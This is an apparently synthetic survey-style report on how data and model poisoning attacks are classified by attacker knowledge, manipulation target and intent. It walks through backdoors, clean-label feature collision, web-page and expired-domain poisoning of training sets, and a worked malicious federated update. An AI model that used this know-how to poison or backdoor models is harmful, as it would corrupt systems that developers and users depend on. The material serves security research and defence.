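# Classifying poisoning attacks by attacker knowledge, manipulation target and intent, and how knowledge affects impact and stealth

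## What poisoning attacks are and how they came to be classified

A poisoning attack interferes with the training of a machine-learning model so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may add altered examples to the training data, overwrite the model's parameters, or change the training procedure. Some attackers want to reduce the model's overall accuracy, while others want to cause one mistake on one chosen input. Security researchers usually classify these attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the victim's system, manipulation target and intent. They use the resulting categories to help estimate how much damage an attack can do and how likely a defender is to notice it.

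A poisoner does not need much expertise. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers, and its practical cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users. In another case, a group of extremists corrupted Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged as baby strollers for Jews. In both cases, people used channels open to ordinary users.

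### Training and its points of entry

Most of the research concerns models that learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph of a road sign labelled "stop" or an e-mail labelled "spam". The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model makes a prediction for an example, and a loss function converts the gap between the prediction and the label into a single number, which is larger for worse predictions. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. After many such steps, the developers check the model on a validation set, which contains examples they kept out of training.

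The program in this loop lowers the loss on whatever data it receives, without checking whether the labels are true. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels, then failed on new data.

How an attacker can poison a model depends on who controls each part of the training process. A victim who trains a model from scratch often collects examples from outside repositories, because gathering and labelling data is expensive, and an attacker can plant examples there. A victim who fine-tunes downloads a model that someone else has trained and trains part of it further on new data, so both the model and the new data may come from untrusted sources. A victim without enough computing power may send the data to a third party and receive a trained model back, in which case a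 malicious third party controls the whole training procedure. In federated learning, many clients compute updates on their own data and a server combines them, so a malicious client can send a corrupted update.

A customer who outsources training can block some of these attacks by validating the returned model. Cinà and colleagues point out that a model with poor accuracy will fail this check, which rules out the usual untargeted attack. A backdoor can pass because it takes effect only when an input contains a trigger, and the customer's validation examples do not contain one. "Sponge" poisoning can also pass because it slows the model's predictions without changing their accuracy.

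### Poisoning and evasion

An evasion attack alters an input after training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. An evasion attacker has to prepare every input meant to fool the model, whereas a poisoning attacker changes the model itself, which can affect inputs the attacker never touched.

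Backdoors count as poisoning, even though the attacker also adds a trigger to an input after training, because the trigger depends on an association that the model learned during the corrupted training. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, are not poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups them with poisoning as attacks that run from data to model, but in its formula for a jailbreak the model's parameters stay fixed.

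Zhao and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for tampering with training data and treat direct tampering with a model's parameters as a separate kind of attack. A wider sense of "poisoning" that covers both is better for comparing attackers, because a client in federated learning may choose to corrupt either the data or the model update.

### The two-level formulation

Researchers commonly write data poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

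$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; A(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(w;\, D \cup P)$$

Here *D* is the set of clean training examples and *P* the set of poison examples, so the victim trains on *D* ∪ *P*. The curly 𝒫 is the collection of all poison sets the attacker can place, given limits on the number of poison examples and on how far each may depart from a normal example. The letter *w* stands for the weights and *L* for the training loss. "Arg min" denotes the weights that minimize that loss, and *w*\* is one such set of weights, which is the trained model. *A* measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The victim solves the inner problem by training as usual, while the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing *P* based on how it will affect training.

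A toy case shows the nesting. The model is a single number *w*, and the loss is the sum of squared distances between *w* and the examples, so training returns their average. With nine clean examples all equal to 10, *w*\* is 10. An attacker who wants to raise *w*\* as far as possible may add one example, no larger than 20. The best choice is 20, which raises *w*\* to (90 + 20) / 10 = 11. The attacker changed *w*\* only through the training data, and the limits in 𝒫 determined how far it could move.

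There is no such shortcut with a neural network, so the attacker has to train one, or approximate training, to learn what a given *P* would do. Cinà and colleagues trace the approach to work by Battista Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Biggio's group calculated how the trained model shifts as a poison example moves, and moved the example step by step in the direction that raised the error on validation data. In that attack, *A* is the validation loss. Wang and Luan write the attacker's aim as a loss to minimise, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

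The formula also shows why the attacker's knowledge matters. To predict *w*\* exactly, an attacker would need the clean data, the loss and the details of the training procedure. An attacker who lacks them can train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and solve the problem on that. The formula does not fully describe every attack. An attacker who overwrites the weights skips the inner problem, and one who interferes with the order of the examples changes how training searches for *w*\* without changing *D*.

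### From Barreno's axes to the present three

In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues, whom Zhao and colleagues credit with introducing poisoning attacks, proposed three axes for classifying attacks on learning systems in general. *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which probe or deceive a finished model. *Security violation* separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs past a system that otherwise works, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. *Specificity* ranges from attacks on particular inputs to indiscriminate ones.

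Every poisoning attack is causative, so Barreno's first axis does not distinguish one poisoning attack from another. The other two axes concern the attacker's goals, and none of the three covers what the attacker knows.

Biggio and colleagues later described the attacker rather than the attack, in terms of goal, knowledge and capability. Cinà and colleagues, who include Biggio, use a version of this framework from Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues. In this version, the goal includes Barreno's security violation and specificity, as well as whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or will accept any. Knowledge covers the training data, the model and the test inputs. Capability covers how the attacker can gain access to training and what changes they can make to examples and labels.

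The three axes of knowledge, manipulation and intent come from this framework. Knowledge is unchanged. Intent corresponds to the attacker's goal, but keeps only its main division, between untargeted and targeted harm. Manipulation keeps the part of capability that describes what the attacker tampers with and extends it to weights and training dynamics, but omits how much the attacker can tamper with.

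### How other schemes divide the field

Recent surveys depart from the three-part classification by attacker knowledge, manipulation target and intent. The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses its own scheme in its reference document AI 100-2, the 2025 edition of which is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

| Scheme | Field it covers | Headings |
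|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | attacks on learning systems | influence; security violation; specificity |
| Cinà and colleagues | poisoning, mainly of image classifiers | goal; knowledge; capability; strategy |
| Zhao and colleagues | data poisoning in deep learning | objective (labels, inputs or both); goal; knowledge; stealthiness; scope; impact; variability |
| Vassilev and colleagues | attacks on AI systems of all kinds | type of system; life-cycle stage; goals and objectives; capabilities and access; knowledge |
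| Wang and Luan | data poisoning, within a wider security survey | goals; label visibility; knowledge; training paradigm |

Goal and knowledge appear in every scheme after Barreno's. The other headings vary with the survey's purpose, and adding more does not always add information. For example, BadNets, an attack from 2017, stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels. Zhao and colleagues class it as data modification by objective, a backdoor by goal, non-stealthy, single-pattern in scope and static in variability. But an attack with a fixed trigger is single-pattern almost by definition, so the goal already determines the scope. Stealthiness is also an awkward heading because a change that a human reviewer overlooks may stand out in a statistical test, so an attack's stealth can be rated only against a specific check.

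Wang and Luan's example of partial knowledge depends on the training paradigm, although they describe their four dimensions as orthogonal, that is, independent of one another. In the example, the attacker knows the rule a server uses to combine updates, which is possible only if training is federated.

NIST's index of attacks shows that one kind of manipulation can serve several aims, which is a good reason to keep manipulation and intent apart. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning three times, under availability violations, integrity violations and supply-chain attacks, each time with a different identifier. Their index for generative systems places backdoor poisoning among privacy compromises, whereas Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy in 2022. However, no single entry should be relied on too heavily, because NIST posted a notice in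 June 2025 that the page where the index begins contains an error.

The main omission from the three axes is the poison budget, which is the number or share of training examples, or of clients, that the attacker controls. Two attacks can fall in the same category on all three axes even if one needs 1 percent of the training data and the other needs a third. Cinà and colleagues therefore record the share separately, in bands of up to 10 percent, up to 30 percent, and more than 30 percent.

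The classification also omits the stage of training. Large language models go through pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment, and each stage gives an attacker a separate opportunity to poison the data. The stage also changes what a knowledge label means. Cinà and colleagues use "training data" in a fine-tuning attack to mean the fine-tuning set, so an attacker with full knowledge in that sense may know nothing about the much larger dataset used to train the original model.

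A third omission is whether the labels look correct. In a label-flip attack, the attacker gives genuine examples false labels, which a careful annotator might catch. In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly changes the examples but leaves their labels correct, which is possible even when human experts assign every label. Both are data poisoning and can serve the same intent.

### A practical use: the FRAME method

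*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) turns a classification of this kind into a risk assessment method for people who run a machine-learning system but know little about attacks on it. It lists attacks by the access each requires. Black-box data poisoning, for instance, has separate entries for an attacker who sees the model's scores, one who sees only its decisions, one who prepares the attack on a substitute model, and one who can only measure things like running time or energy use. Many of these entries are split again by whether the attacker has the real training data or only a similar set.

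The system's owner picks one threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire with that person in mind. How easily could this person alter the training data, influence the labels, or find a comparable dataset? The method converts the answers into numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies those that matter for a given attack, which yields a feasibility score. After rescaling, it multiplies feasibility by the success rate of similar attacks in the published literature, then by the severity of the harm, and reports a risk between 0 and 10. Hard exclusions apply too: if users see only the model's decisions, attacks that require its scores or its internals receive a zero. (The printed formula for severity contains a slip. It is a product of terms of the form "one minus the score", which falls as the harm gets worse, while the accompanying text has it rise.)

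Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems, and three experts gave its rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. The experts saw the rankings while judging them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with independent rankings. The success rates also depend on records that a language model extracted from papers. In a manual check of 50 records, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

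One of the six systems scores product reviews for an online shop, and the threat actor can submit reviews while posing as a buyer. The five highest-ranked attacks are two evasion attacks, scoring 5.984 and 5.593, followed by two that slow the system down and one that copies the model. None is a poisoning attack. The scoring method may partly explain this, because each additional requirement multiplies the feasibility score by a number no greater than one. Three requirements at 0.8 each give 0.51, and six give 0.26. A poisoner has to get reviews past any filtering the owner applies and into the training set, then wait for the shop to retrain the model. Shapira and colleagues keep the owners' answers confidential, so readers cannot tell which of these requirements lowered poisoning's rank.

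## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual white-box and black-box labels are too rigid for realistic attackers. In its example, a commercial malware detector may use a well-known type of model trained on private files from customers' computers, so an attacker could know the algorithm thoroughly but know hardly anything about the data. An outsider can also reproduce some of the detector's inputs, such as the system calls a program makes, while the company keeps others secret, such as a program's reputation score.

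### The parts of knowledge

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its loss function and, "possibly", the trained weights. Separating the model's architecture from the way it learns, and adding the victim's defence, gives six parts:

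- the training data, meaning the victim's clean examples and their labels
- the features, which are the measurements the system takes from each raw input, such as the permissions an Android app requests
- the architecture, which is the type of model and its layout, such as the number of layers in a neural network
- the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are settings the developers choose before training, such as the size of each step
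- the current weights, meaning the values the weights have when the attacker prepares the poison
- the defence, which may be a filter on incoming data or a training rule that limits the influence of any one example

A white-box attacker knows all of these, except possibly the defence. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and works from what an outsider can find out or guess, such as the model's task. A gray-box attacker is anyone in between. Knowledge of the defence should be noted separately, because an attacker can know a model completely and still not know how its owner filters new data.

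An attacker can also have partial knowledge of each part. They may have a tenth of the training set, or have none of it and collect similar examples elsewhere, called surrogate data. For systems in which a program first selects the most useful features, *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) distinguishes between knowing the selection procedure and knowing which features it picked. An attacker may know only the procedure, and the paper describes also knowing the picked features as "a very pessimistic setting".

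Cinà and colleagues also count the test inputs as part of the attacker's knowledge. They found that some attacks depend on having the exact inputs that the trained model is meant to get wrong, a requirement earlier papers had not mentioned. An attack built around one photograph may not work on another photograph of the same kind of object. This knowledge concerns the attacker's goal more than the victim's system, so it does not affect whether an attack is classed as white-box, gray-box or black-box.

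### Why even a white-box poisoner has to predict

In an evasion attack, "white-box" means that the attacker can read the finished model's weights and test an altered input on an exact copy. A poisoner has to prepare the poison before the victim trains on it, so the final weights do not exist yet, and they will depend on the poison.

*De-Pois* (2021), a paper on defending against poisoning, includes the trained model's parameters in what a white-box attacker knows. If the victim trains from scratch on the poisoned data, nobody can have those parameters in advance, so the definition makes sense only if it refers to a model the victim trained earlier on clean data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) covers both situations, with the attacker adding poison either at the start of training or when the victim updates an existing model. An attacker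 who waits for the update can read useful weights beforehand, but must still work out how the update will change them.

An attacker with full knowledge can make this prediction, but not easily. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that earlier attacks replaced the training problem with equations that hold at its exact solution, which works for support vector machines and a few other simple models but not for neural networks. Their method approximates the effect of a poison example by retracing the steps of training in reverse. They also describe an attacker who knows the victim's learning algorithm but cannot solve the resulting problem, and so works on a simpler surrogate. They class this attacker as having limited knowledge, although the attacker's limitation is computational.

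Randomness in training also limits how well an attacker can predict the result. In the earlier averaging example, an attacker who knows that all nine clean examples equal 10 can calculate beforehand that adding a poison example of 20 will give 11. But if the victim drops one of the ten examples at random before training, the result is 10 when the poison is dropped and 100/9, or about 11.1, when a clean example is dropped. The average over the ten equally likely cases is still 11, but no single training run returns 11.

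The same thing happens with real models. Suciu and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of an image classifier. Of 100 attacks, 78 appeared to succeed on the attacker's own copy, but only 70 of those worked on the victim. They traced the gap to the software, which processed the examples in an order that varied between runs and so produced slightly different weights. In their malware experiment, where the victim was a much simpler linear model, the white-box attacker expected a 50 percent success rate and achieved it.

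### Where authors draw the lines

Most authors define the white-box extreme in the same or nearly the same way. They disagree about how to classify attackers who prepare the poison on a surrogate model, attackers who send queries to the victim, and attackers who know everything except the defence.

Cinà and colleagues call an attack prepared on a surrogate a black-box transfer attack, though they acknowledge that it assumes partial knowledge of the training data, the model or both. Their classification has no gray-box level. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) and *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) both classify the same procedure as gray-box. The 2025 paper calls the surrogate a "shadow model".

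The disagreement arises because attackers with very different knowledge can use transfer-based attacks. One attacker may build the surrogate with the victim's real architecture and half of its data, and another may build it from guesses. It is clearer to label the attack by the inside knowledge used to build the surrogate, which makes the first attacker gray-box and the second black-box.

Papers also disagree about how to classify attacks that query the victim's model. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of evasion attacks, classifies query-based attacks as gray-box and transfer-based attacks as black-box. The survey notes that it departs from the traditional division because a query extracts information from the victim's model, whereas an attacker who works on a surrogate learns nothing directly from the victim. *Adversarial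 Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) classifies an attacker who receives only the predicted label as black-box and one who also receives the model's confidence score as gray-box.

The third point of dispute is whether a white-box attacker knows the defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) counts attackers as white-box only if they know the features, the type of classifier, the learning algorithm, the hyperparameters, the training data and any defence. Its gray-box attacker can know all of that except the defence. Rosenberg and colleagues call that attacker white-box and add a fourth level, "transparent-box", for an attacker who knows the defence as well. NIST (2025) falls between the two, with a white-box definition that also covers attackers who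 adapt to the victim's defences, provided that the analyst records what the attackers know about those defences.

A few definitions are too loose to separate the levels. *Gradient Shaping* defines white-box attackers as knowing the data, features, algorithm and parameters "at least partially", which would include someone with a small sample of the data and a rough idea of the other three. In *Multi-Agent Framework*, a gray-box attacker has partial access to some of the victim's assets, and a white-box attacker may have internal access to some of them. Under the stricter definitions in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022), a white-box attacker has both the labelled data and the algorithm with its parameters, a gray-box attacker has one of the two, and a black-box attacker has neither.

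The table shows how each source labels the disputed attackers. A dash means that the source gives no rule for the case.

| Source | Prepares the attack on a surrogate | Sends queries to the victim's model | Knows all but the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | black-box | black-box | — |
| Shapira and colleagues | black-box, even with the real training data | black-box | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | black-box | gray-box | — |
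| Rosenberg and colleagues | often black-box | black-box for labels, gray-box for confidence scores | white-box |
| Ramirez and colleagues | — | black-box | gray-box |
| Qiu | black-box | — | — |
| NIST | gray-box, if the attacker has data like the victim's | black-box | — |
| *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* | gray-box | — | — |
| *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* | gray-box | gray-box | — |

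A reader who compares "black-box" success rates from two papers may therefore be comparing attackers who knew quite different things. Suciu and colleagues found such a difference in the evasion literature, where one paper's black-box attacker knew every feature and another's had only the raw data.

### Knowledge and capability

Knowledge is what the attacker can find out about the victim's system. It is separate from capability, which is what the attacker can do to that system. An employee who can read a training database but not change it knows a lot about the system but cannot poison the data. A customer whose reviews go straight into the training set can poison the model without knowing what kind of model it is.

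Several schemes mix knowledge with capability. *SoK* (2025), a study of defences against backdoors, defines its white-, gray- and black-box settings by "access and control", for attacker and defender together. In the white-box setting, both have full access to the model, the training process and the data, although the defender does not know whether the data contains poison. Gray-box means anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. One case it includes is an attacker who can inject examples into part of the training data but cannot control the training procedure, which describes only capability. The gray-box category is so broad that the study's experiments did not follow a specific threat model.

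Rosenberg and colleagues treat access to the training set as a separate axis, with the values none, read, add and modify. This is an improvement, but the axis mixes knowledge ("read") with capabilities ("add" and "modify"). An attacker must be able to add or modify examples to poison the training set, and reading the existing examples can help them choose better poison.

NIST lists the ability to send queries as a capability, alongside control over training data, labels, test inputs, model parameters and source code. This is better than listing it as knowledge, because a query is something the attacker does, although it can produce knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues mention attackers who first reverse-engineer a model, for instance through queries, and then attack it with white-box knowledge. An attacker's knowledge category can therefore change during a single attack, so a label should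 include the point at which it applies.

Queries are also less useful to a poisoner than to an evasion attacker. An evasion attacker can submit an altered input, look at the answer and try again. A poisoner who queries a deployed model learns about weights from past training, and has to wait for the victim to retrain before seeing any effect of new poison. Shapira and colleagues accordingly list poisoning with feedback during training separately from poisoning with feedback while the model is in service. An attacker can retrain a surrogate at will and so avoid this delay, which probably helps explain why, as Cinà and colleagues observe, most black-box poisoning attacks rely on surrogates rather than queries.

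Qiu holds that poisoning inherently requires some access to the model or the data. In Qiu's comparison of 11 published attacks, five are white-box only, one is gray-box only and none is black-box only. But for some attacks, the ability to add examples is enough. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker uses a blacklisted address to send messages that resemble ordinary mail. The filter labels them as spam because of the sender and later trains on them. The attacker needs to know that the filter learns from the mail it blocks, but doesn't need access to the model or a surrogate.

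### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues replace the three boxes with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL.

*Features* are the measurements the attacker knows. The researchers place an attacker on this dimension by asking which features the victim could keep secret and whether the attacker can obtain their exact values. For example, a detector that runs suspicious programs in a private test environment produces measurements that outsiders do not have.

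*Algorithms* covers the model's type, how it learns and its parameters. An attacker who does not know these has to choose a different algorithm for the surrogate model and hope that the poison also works on the target.

*Instances* are the labelled training examples available to the attacker. They may be the victim's whole training set, part of it, or a separate collection from a similar source. If the data is poor, the attacker may prepare poison that exploits gaps in the surrogate's training set that are absent from the victim's, and so overestimate how well the attack will work.

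*Leverage*, the set of features the attacker can change, is the only dimension that concerns capability. For example, an attacker may know that a detector uses a company's size as a feature but be unable to change that size.

Of the six parts listed earlier, "algorithms" combines the architecture, the learning algorithm with its hyperparameters, and the current weights. Suciu and colleagues treat the defence and the number of poison examples as constraints on the attacker's plan, not as dimensions.

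StingRay is a targeted attack designed to test the model. It tries to make the victim misclassify one chosen item while leaving the rest of its performance intact. The attacker cannot assign labels, so StingRay takes training examples that already have the label the attacker wants and makes them slightly more like the chosen item.

The researchers then tested attackers restricted along each dimension against two victim models. One was a neural network that classifies small photographs, which they trained on clean data and then updated with batches containing up to 64 poison images in total. The other was Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, which they trained from scratch with up to 425 poison apps, about 0.5 percent of the training set. They ran 100 attacks per setting on the image classifier and 1,717 on Drebin.

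In the next table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of attacks that looked successful on the attacker's surrogate. The second is the percentage that also worked on the victim.

| Restriction | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 78 / 70 | 50 / 50 |
| Features | 39% hidden: 87 / 63; 66% hidden: 84 / 71 | 40% hidden: 77 / 12; 80% hidden: 79 / 3 |
| Algorithms | one layer fewer: 83 / 65; narrower layers: 75 / 67 | different training method: 42 / 33; unknown hyperparameters: 38 / 35 |
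| Instances | 70% of the training set: 73 / 68 | 10% of the training set: 69 / 27; similar data only: 53 / 21 or, with a larger collection, 36 / 29 |
| Leverage | 25% of each image: 80 / 70; 75% of each image: 83 / 78 | about 40% of features: 32 / 32 |

On the malware detector, hiding features from the attacker reduced the attack's success the most. With 40 percent of the features hidden, the success rate fell from 50 to 12 percent, while the attacker still expected 77 percent. Hiding the hyperparameters lowered the success rate only to 35 percent. Keeping the features secret would protect this detector much better than keeping the algorithm secret.

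Success varied less on the image classifier, staying between 62 and 78 percent in every setting. In several cases a more restricted attacker did better, and Suciu and colleagues conclude that success may not rise steadily with knowledge. In one comparison, an attacker with more training images succeeded 62 percent of the time, against 69 percent for one with fewer. They suggest that the extra images, which the victim did not have, led the attacker to build poison on examples missing from the victim's training set. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With 100 attacks per setting, chance alone can easily move a success rate near 70 percent by four or five points, and differences of seven or eight points between two such rates are not unusual. The drops on the malware detector are far too large to be explained by chance.

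An evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits behaved very differently under similar restrictions. With full knowledge, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 3 percent when the attacker lacked a third of the features, to between 10 and 20 percent with a smaller surrogate network, and to 18 percent when the attacker had only 70 percent of the training data. So findings about how knowledge affects evasion attacks may not hold for poisoning. The exact gap is hard to interpret, though, because the two image experiments used different datasets and networks.

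The leverage results show why capability should have its own entry. An attacker who had full knowledge but controlled only about 40 percent of the features succeeded against the malware detector 32 percent of the time instead of 50. When the attacker also had only a tenth of the training data, success fell to 16 percent, close to the 17 percent expected if the effects of the two limits multiplied (50 × 0.64 × 0.54).

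Two other victim systems showed this more clearly. One used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit. The simulated attacker could post on Twitter but could not change the databases or add a vulnerability to the training set. Despite having complete white-box knowledge, this attacker succeeded in 6 percent of cases. The other system predicted data breaches at companies, and attacks on it succeeded in 5 percent of cases with limited leverage and 63 percent with more.

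### A fine-tuned open-weight model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and fine-tunes it on private data. An attacker can download the same model and so knows its architecture, features and starting weights. The attacker does not know the private data and may have to guess the hyperparameters and the defence.

NIST gives this combination, knowledge of the model and its parameters but not of the training data, as an example of gray-box knowledge, and Qiu's rule leads to the same label. The attack is not white-box, even though the weights are public, because those are only the weights from which the company's training begins. Under Cinà and colleagues' two-level scheme, the same person would be a black-box transfer attacker, since the knowledge is incomplete and the attacker would have to fine-tune a surrogate on similar data.

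The public weights help the attacker more when the company changes less of the model. In the fine-tuning that Cinà and colleagues describe, the victim leaves the feature extractor unchanged and trains only the final classifier. The attacker then knows most of the finished model exactly and has to predict only the classifier. If the company retrains every layer, the attacker knows the starting weights but much less about the finished model.

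An attacker who downloads the weights does not gain access to the company's private data. To poison the fine-tuning, the attacker needs a separate way to insert data, such as sending customer messages that the company adds to its training set. A malicious publisher of the open-weight model can instead alter the weights before anyone downloads them.

### A client in federated learning

In federated learning, the server sends the shared model to the clients in each round, so a malicious client knows the model's architecture and current weights. It also knows its own data and the training code clients are meant to run. It does not know the other clients' data, and it may not know how the server combines or filters updates.

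*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) models a slightly better-informed attacker, who also knows the server's rule for combining updates but has only surrogate data in place of the real training set. According to the paper, this setup assumes much more communication between attacker and model than traditional data poisoning does.

This client is gray-box, but it sees the parameters and not the other users' samples, so it fits neither the white-box nor the gray-box definition in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025). That paper studies a related setting, in which several users' inputs continue to adjust a shared model after deployment. Its white-box attacker has the current parameters, the gradients and the other users' samples. Its gray-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the samples and relies on a surrogate. *FedPoisonTTP* treats the white-box attacker as unrealistic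 and uses it as an upper bound on the damage, which is a good use of the label. Even this attacker has to predict how the model will change, because its objective depends on the model after it has adapted to both poisoned and honest inputs.

The federated client has one advantage over someone who poisons a dataset once: the prediction need only reach one round ahead, and the next shared model shows how accurate it was. Suppose that *n* clients take part and the server adds the plain average of their updates to the current weights. In a round that takes the weights from *w* to *w*′, a client that sent the update *u* can then calculate the sum of all the other updates:

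$$\text{sum of the others' updates} = n(w' - w) - u$$

The client learns this only after the round ends, and a server can prevent the calculation by hiding *n* or combining updates in a more complicated way. Still, the client's knowledge grows during training, and a label fixed at the start would not reflect that.

Two malicious clients with the same knowledge can have very different capabilities. A client may be able to send any update it likes, but if the server verifies that updates come from real training, the client can corrupt only its own data. How much a malicious client can change the shared model also depends on the number of honest clients.

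### The editor of a public web page

The last case is someone who can edit one public page that an AI developer may later collect as training text. This person is a black-box attacker because they do not know the developer's architecture, algorithm, weights or defence. They may not even know which developer will collect the page.

The editor can learn more about the system without gaining any more control over the training data. If a developer announces that it trains on a public collection of web pages, the editor can download the same collection and now knows the training data, but can still change only one page. Muñoz-González and colleagues classify knowing the training data but not the learning algorithm as limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, which this report calls gray-box.

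The editor also needs to know when the developer will collect the page, which none of the six parts includes. If another editor reverses the change before then, the attack fails, whatever the attacker knows about the model. The *Gradient Shaping* paper assumes that the attacker controls when poison enters training, but a page editor controls only when the edit is made, not when the developer collects the page.

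An attacker who works through a public channel can know more than the page editor does. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) considers an attacker who submits program files to a source from which a malware detector regularly takes new training examples. This attacker is gray-box because the training set is private, but the attacker can compute nearly the same features as the defender and trains a proxy model on public files. The attacker's capability is still close to the page editor's, because the attacker can submit files but the defender's system labels each one harmless or malicious, or leaves it out of training.

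## What the attacker manipulates: data, model or training dynamics

The page editor, the federated client and the publisher of an open-weight model know different amounts about their victims, and they can also alter different things. The editor can change some training text, the client can change the update it sends, and the publisher can change the weights. The manipulation axis classifies an attack by the object the attacker alters:

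- In data poisoning, the attacker changes, adds or relabels training examples.
- In model poisoning, the attacker changes a model's weights directly, or the updates that a server combines into a shared model.
- In a training-dynamics attack, the attacker changes how training runs, such as the order of the examples or the loss, and leaves the examples themselves alone.

According to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), poisoners nearly always modify training data and only sometimes control part or all of the training procedure.

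### Data: labels, inputs or both

A data poisoner can change a labelled example's input, its label, or both. Zhao and colleagues call this division the attack's "objective", although it concerns what the attacker changes and not why. Surveys that use "objective" or "target" in this way subdivide only data poisoning and leave out the manipulation of weights and training dynamics.

Changing labels alone can add noise, but it can also plant a backdoor, as in FLIP, a method cited by Zhao and colleagues. An attacker can also change both inputs and labels. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a simple example in which the attacker adds a small magenta square to some photographs and changes their labels to "airliner".

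Feature collision changes only the inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe its objective. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. They start from ordinary dog photographs and alter each one by solving

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

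Here *x*ₜ is the fish photograph, *x*_b the original dog photograph and *x*ₚ the poison. The function *f* is a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that a network uses to classify it. The first term pulls the poison's features toward those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog photograph. β sets the balance between the two terms. A model that trains on several such poisons, all labelled "dog", may learn to classify images with similar features as dogs, including the fish photograph.

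The second term makes the attack clean-label because it keeps the poison looking like a dog, so its label still looks right to a reviewer. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) defines clean-label attacks more strictly, requiring the attacker to keep the original labels and make only changes too small for people to notice.

Zhao and colleagues treat input modification and clean-label poisoning as the same thing, but an attack can be one without being the other. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, by buying expired domains. Because the collection stores captions and web addresses, the buyer of a domain could replace a picture but not its caption. If the new picture did not match the caption, a reviewer would see a wrong label even though the attacker had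 changed only the input. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* mentions attackers who add only genuine images with correct labels, which is clean-label poisoning without any input modification.

### Model: weights and federated updates

The simplest way to poison a model is to overwrite its weights after training. An attacker can also tamper with the weights before training begins. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Grosse and colleagues on networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Grosse and colleagues rearranged the starting weights, keeping the same set of values, so that many units were likely to output zero and stop learning. The victim then trains normally on clean data, but this is still model poisoning because the attacker altered the weights.

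In federated learning, a malicious client can poison the shared model through its update. Suppose ten clients take part, the model has a single weight, and the server averages their updates. Nine honest clients each send +0.1, and the tenth wants the average to be −0.1. It needs an update *u* such that

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + u}{10} = -0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = -1 - 0.9 = -1.9$$

The malicious update is nineteen times the size of an honest one. Part of it cancels the honest clients' total, and the rest supplies the total the attacker wants. With 100 clients and the same aim, the update would have to be −19.9. A plain average does not limit how large an update can be, and *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* cites a proof that a single malicious worker can make the trained model useless.

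The server can limit the damage by capping the size of updates. If it accepts nothing larger than 0.1 in either direction, the lowest update the tenth client can send is −0.1, and the average stays positive at 0.08. If the server uses the median of the ten updates instead of the average, the result is still +0.1.

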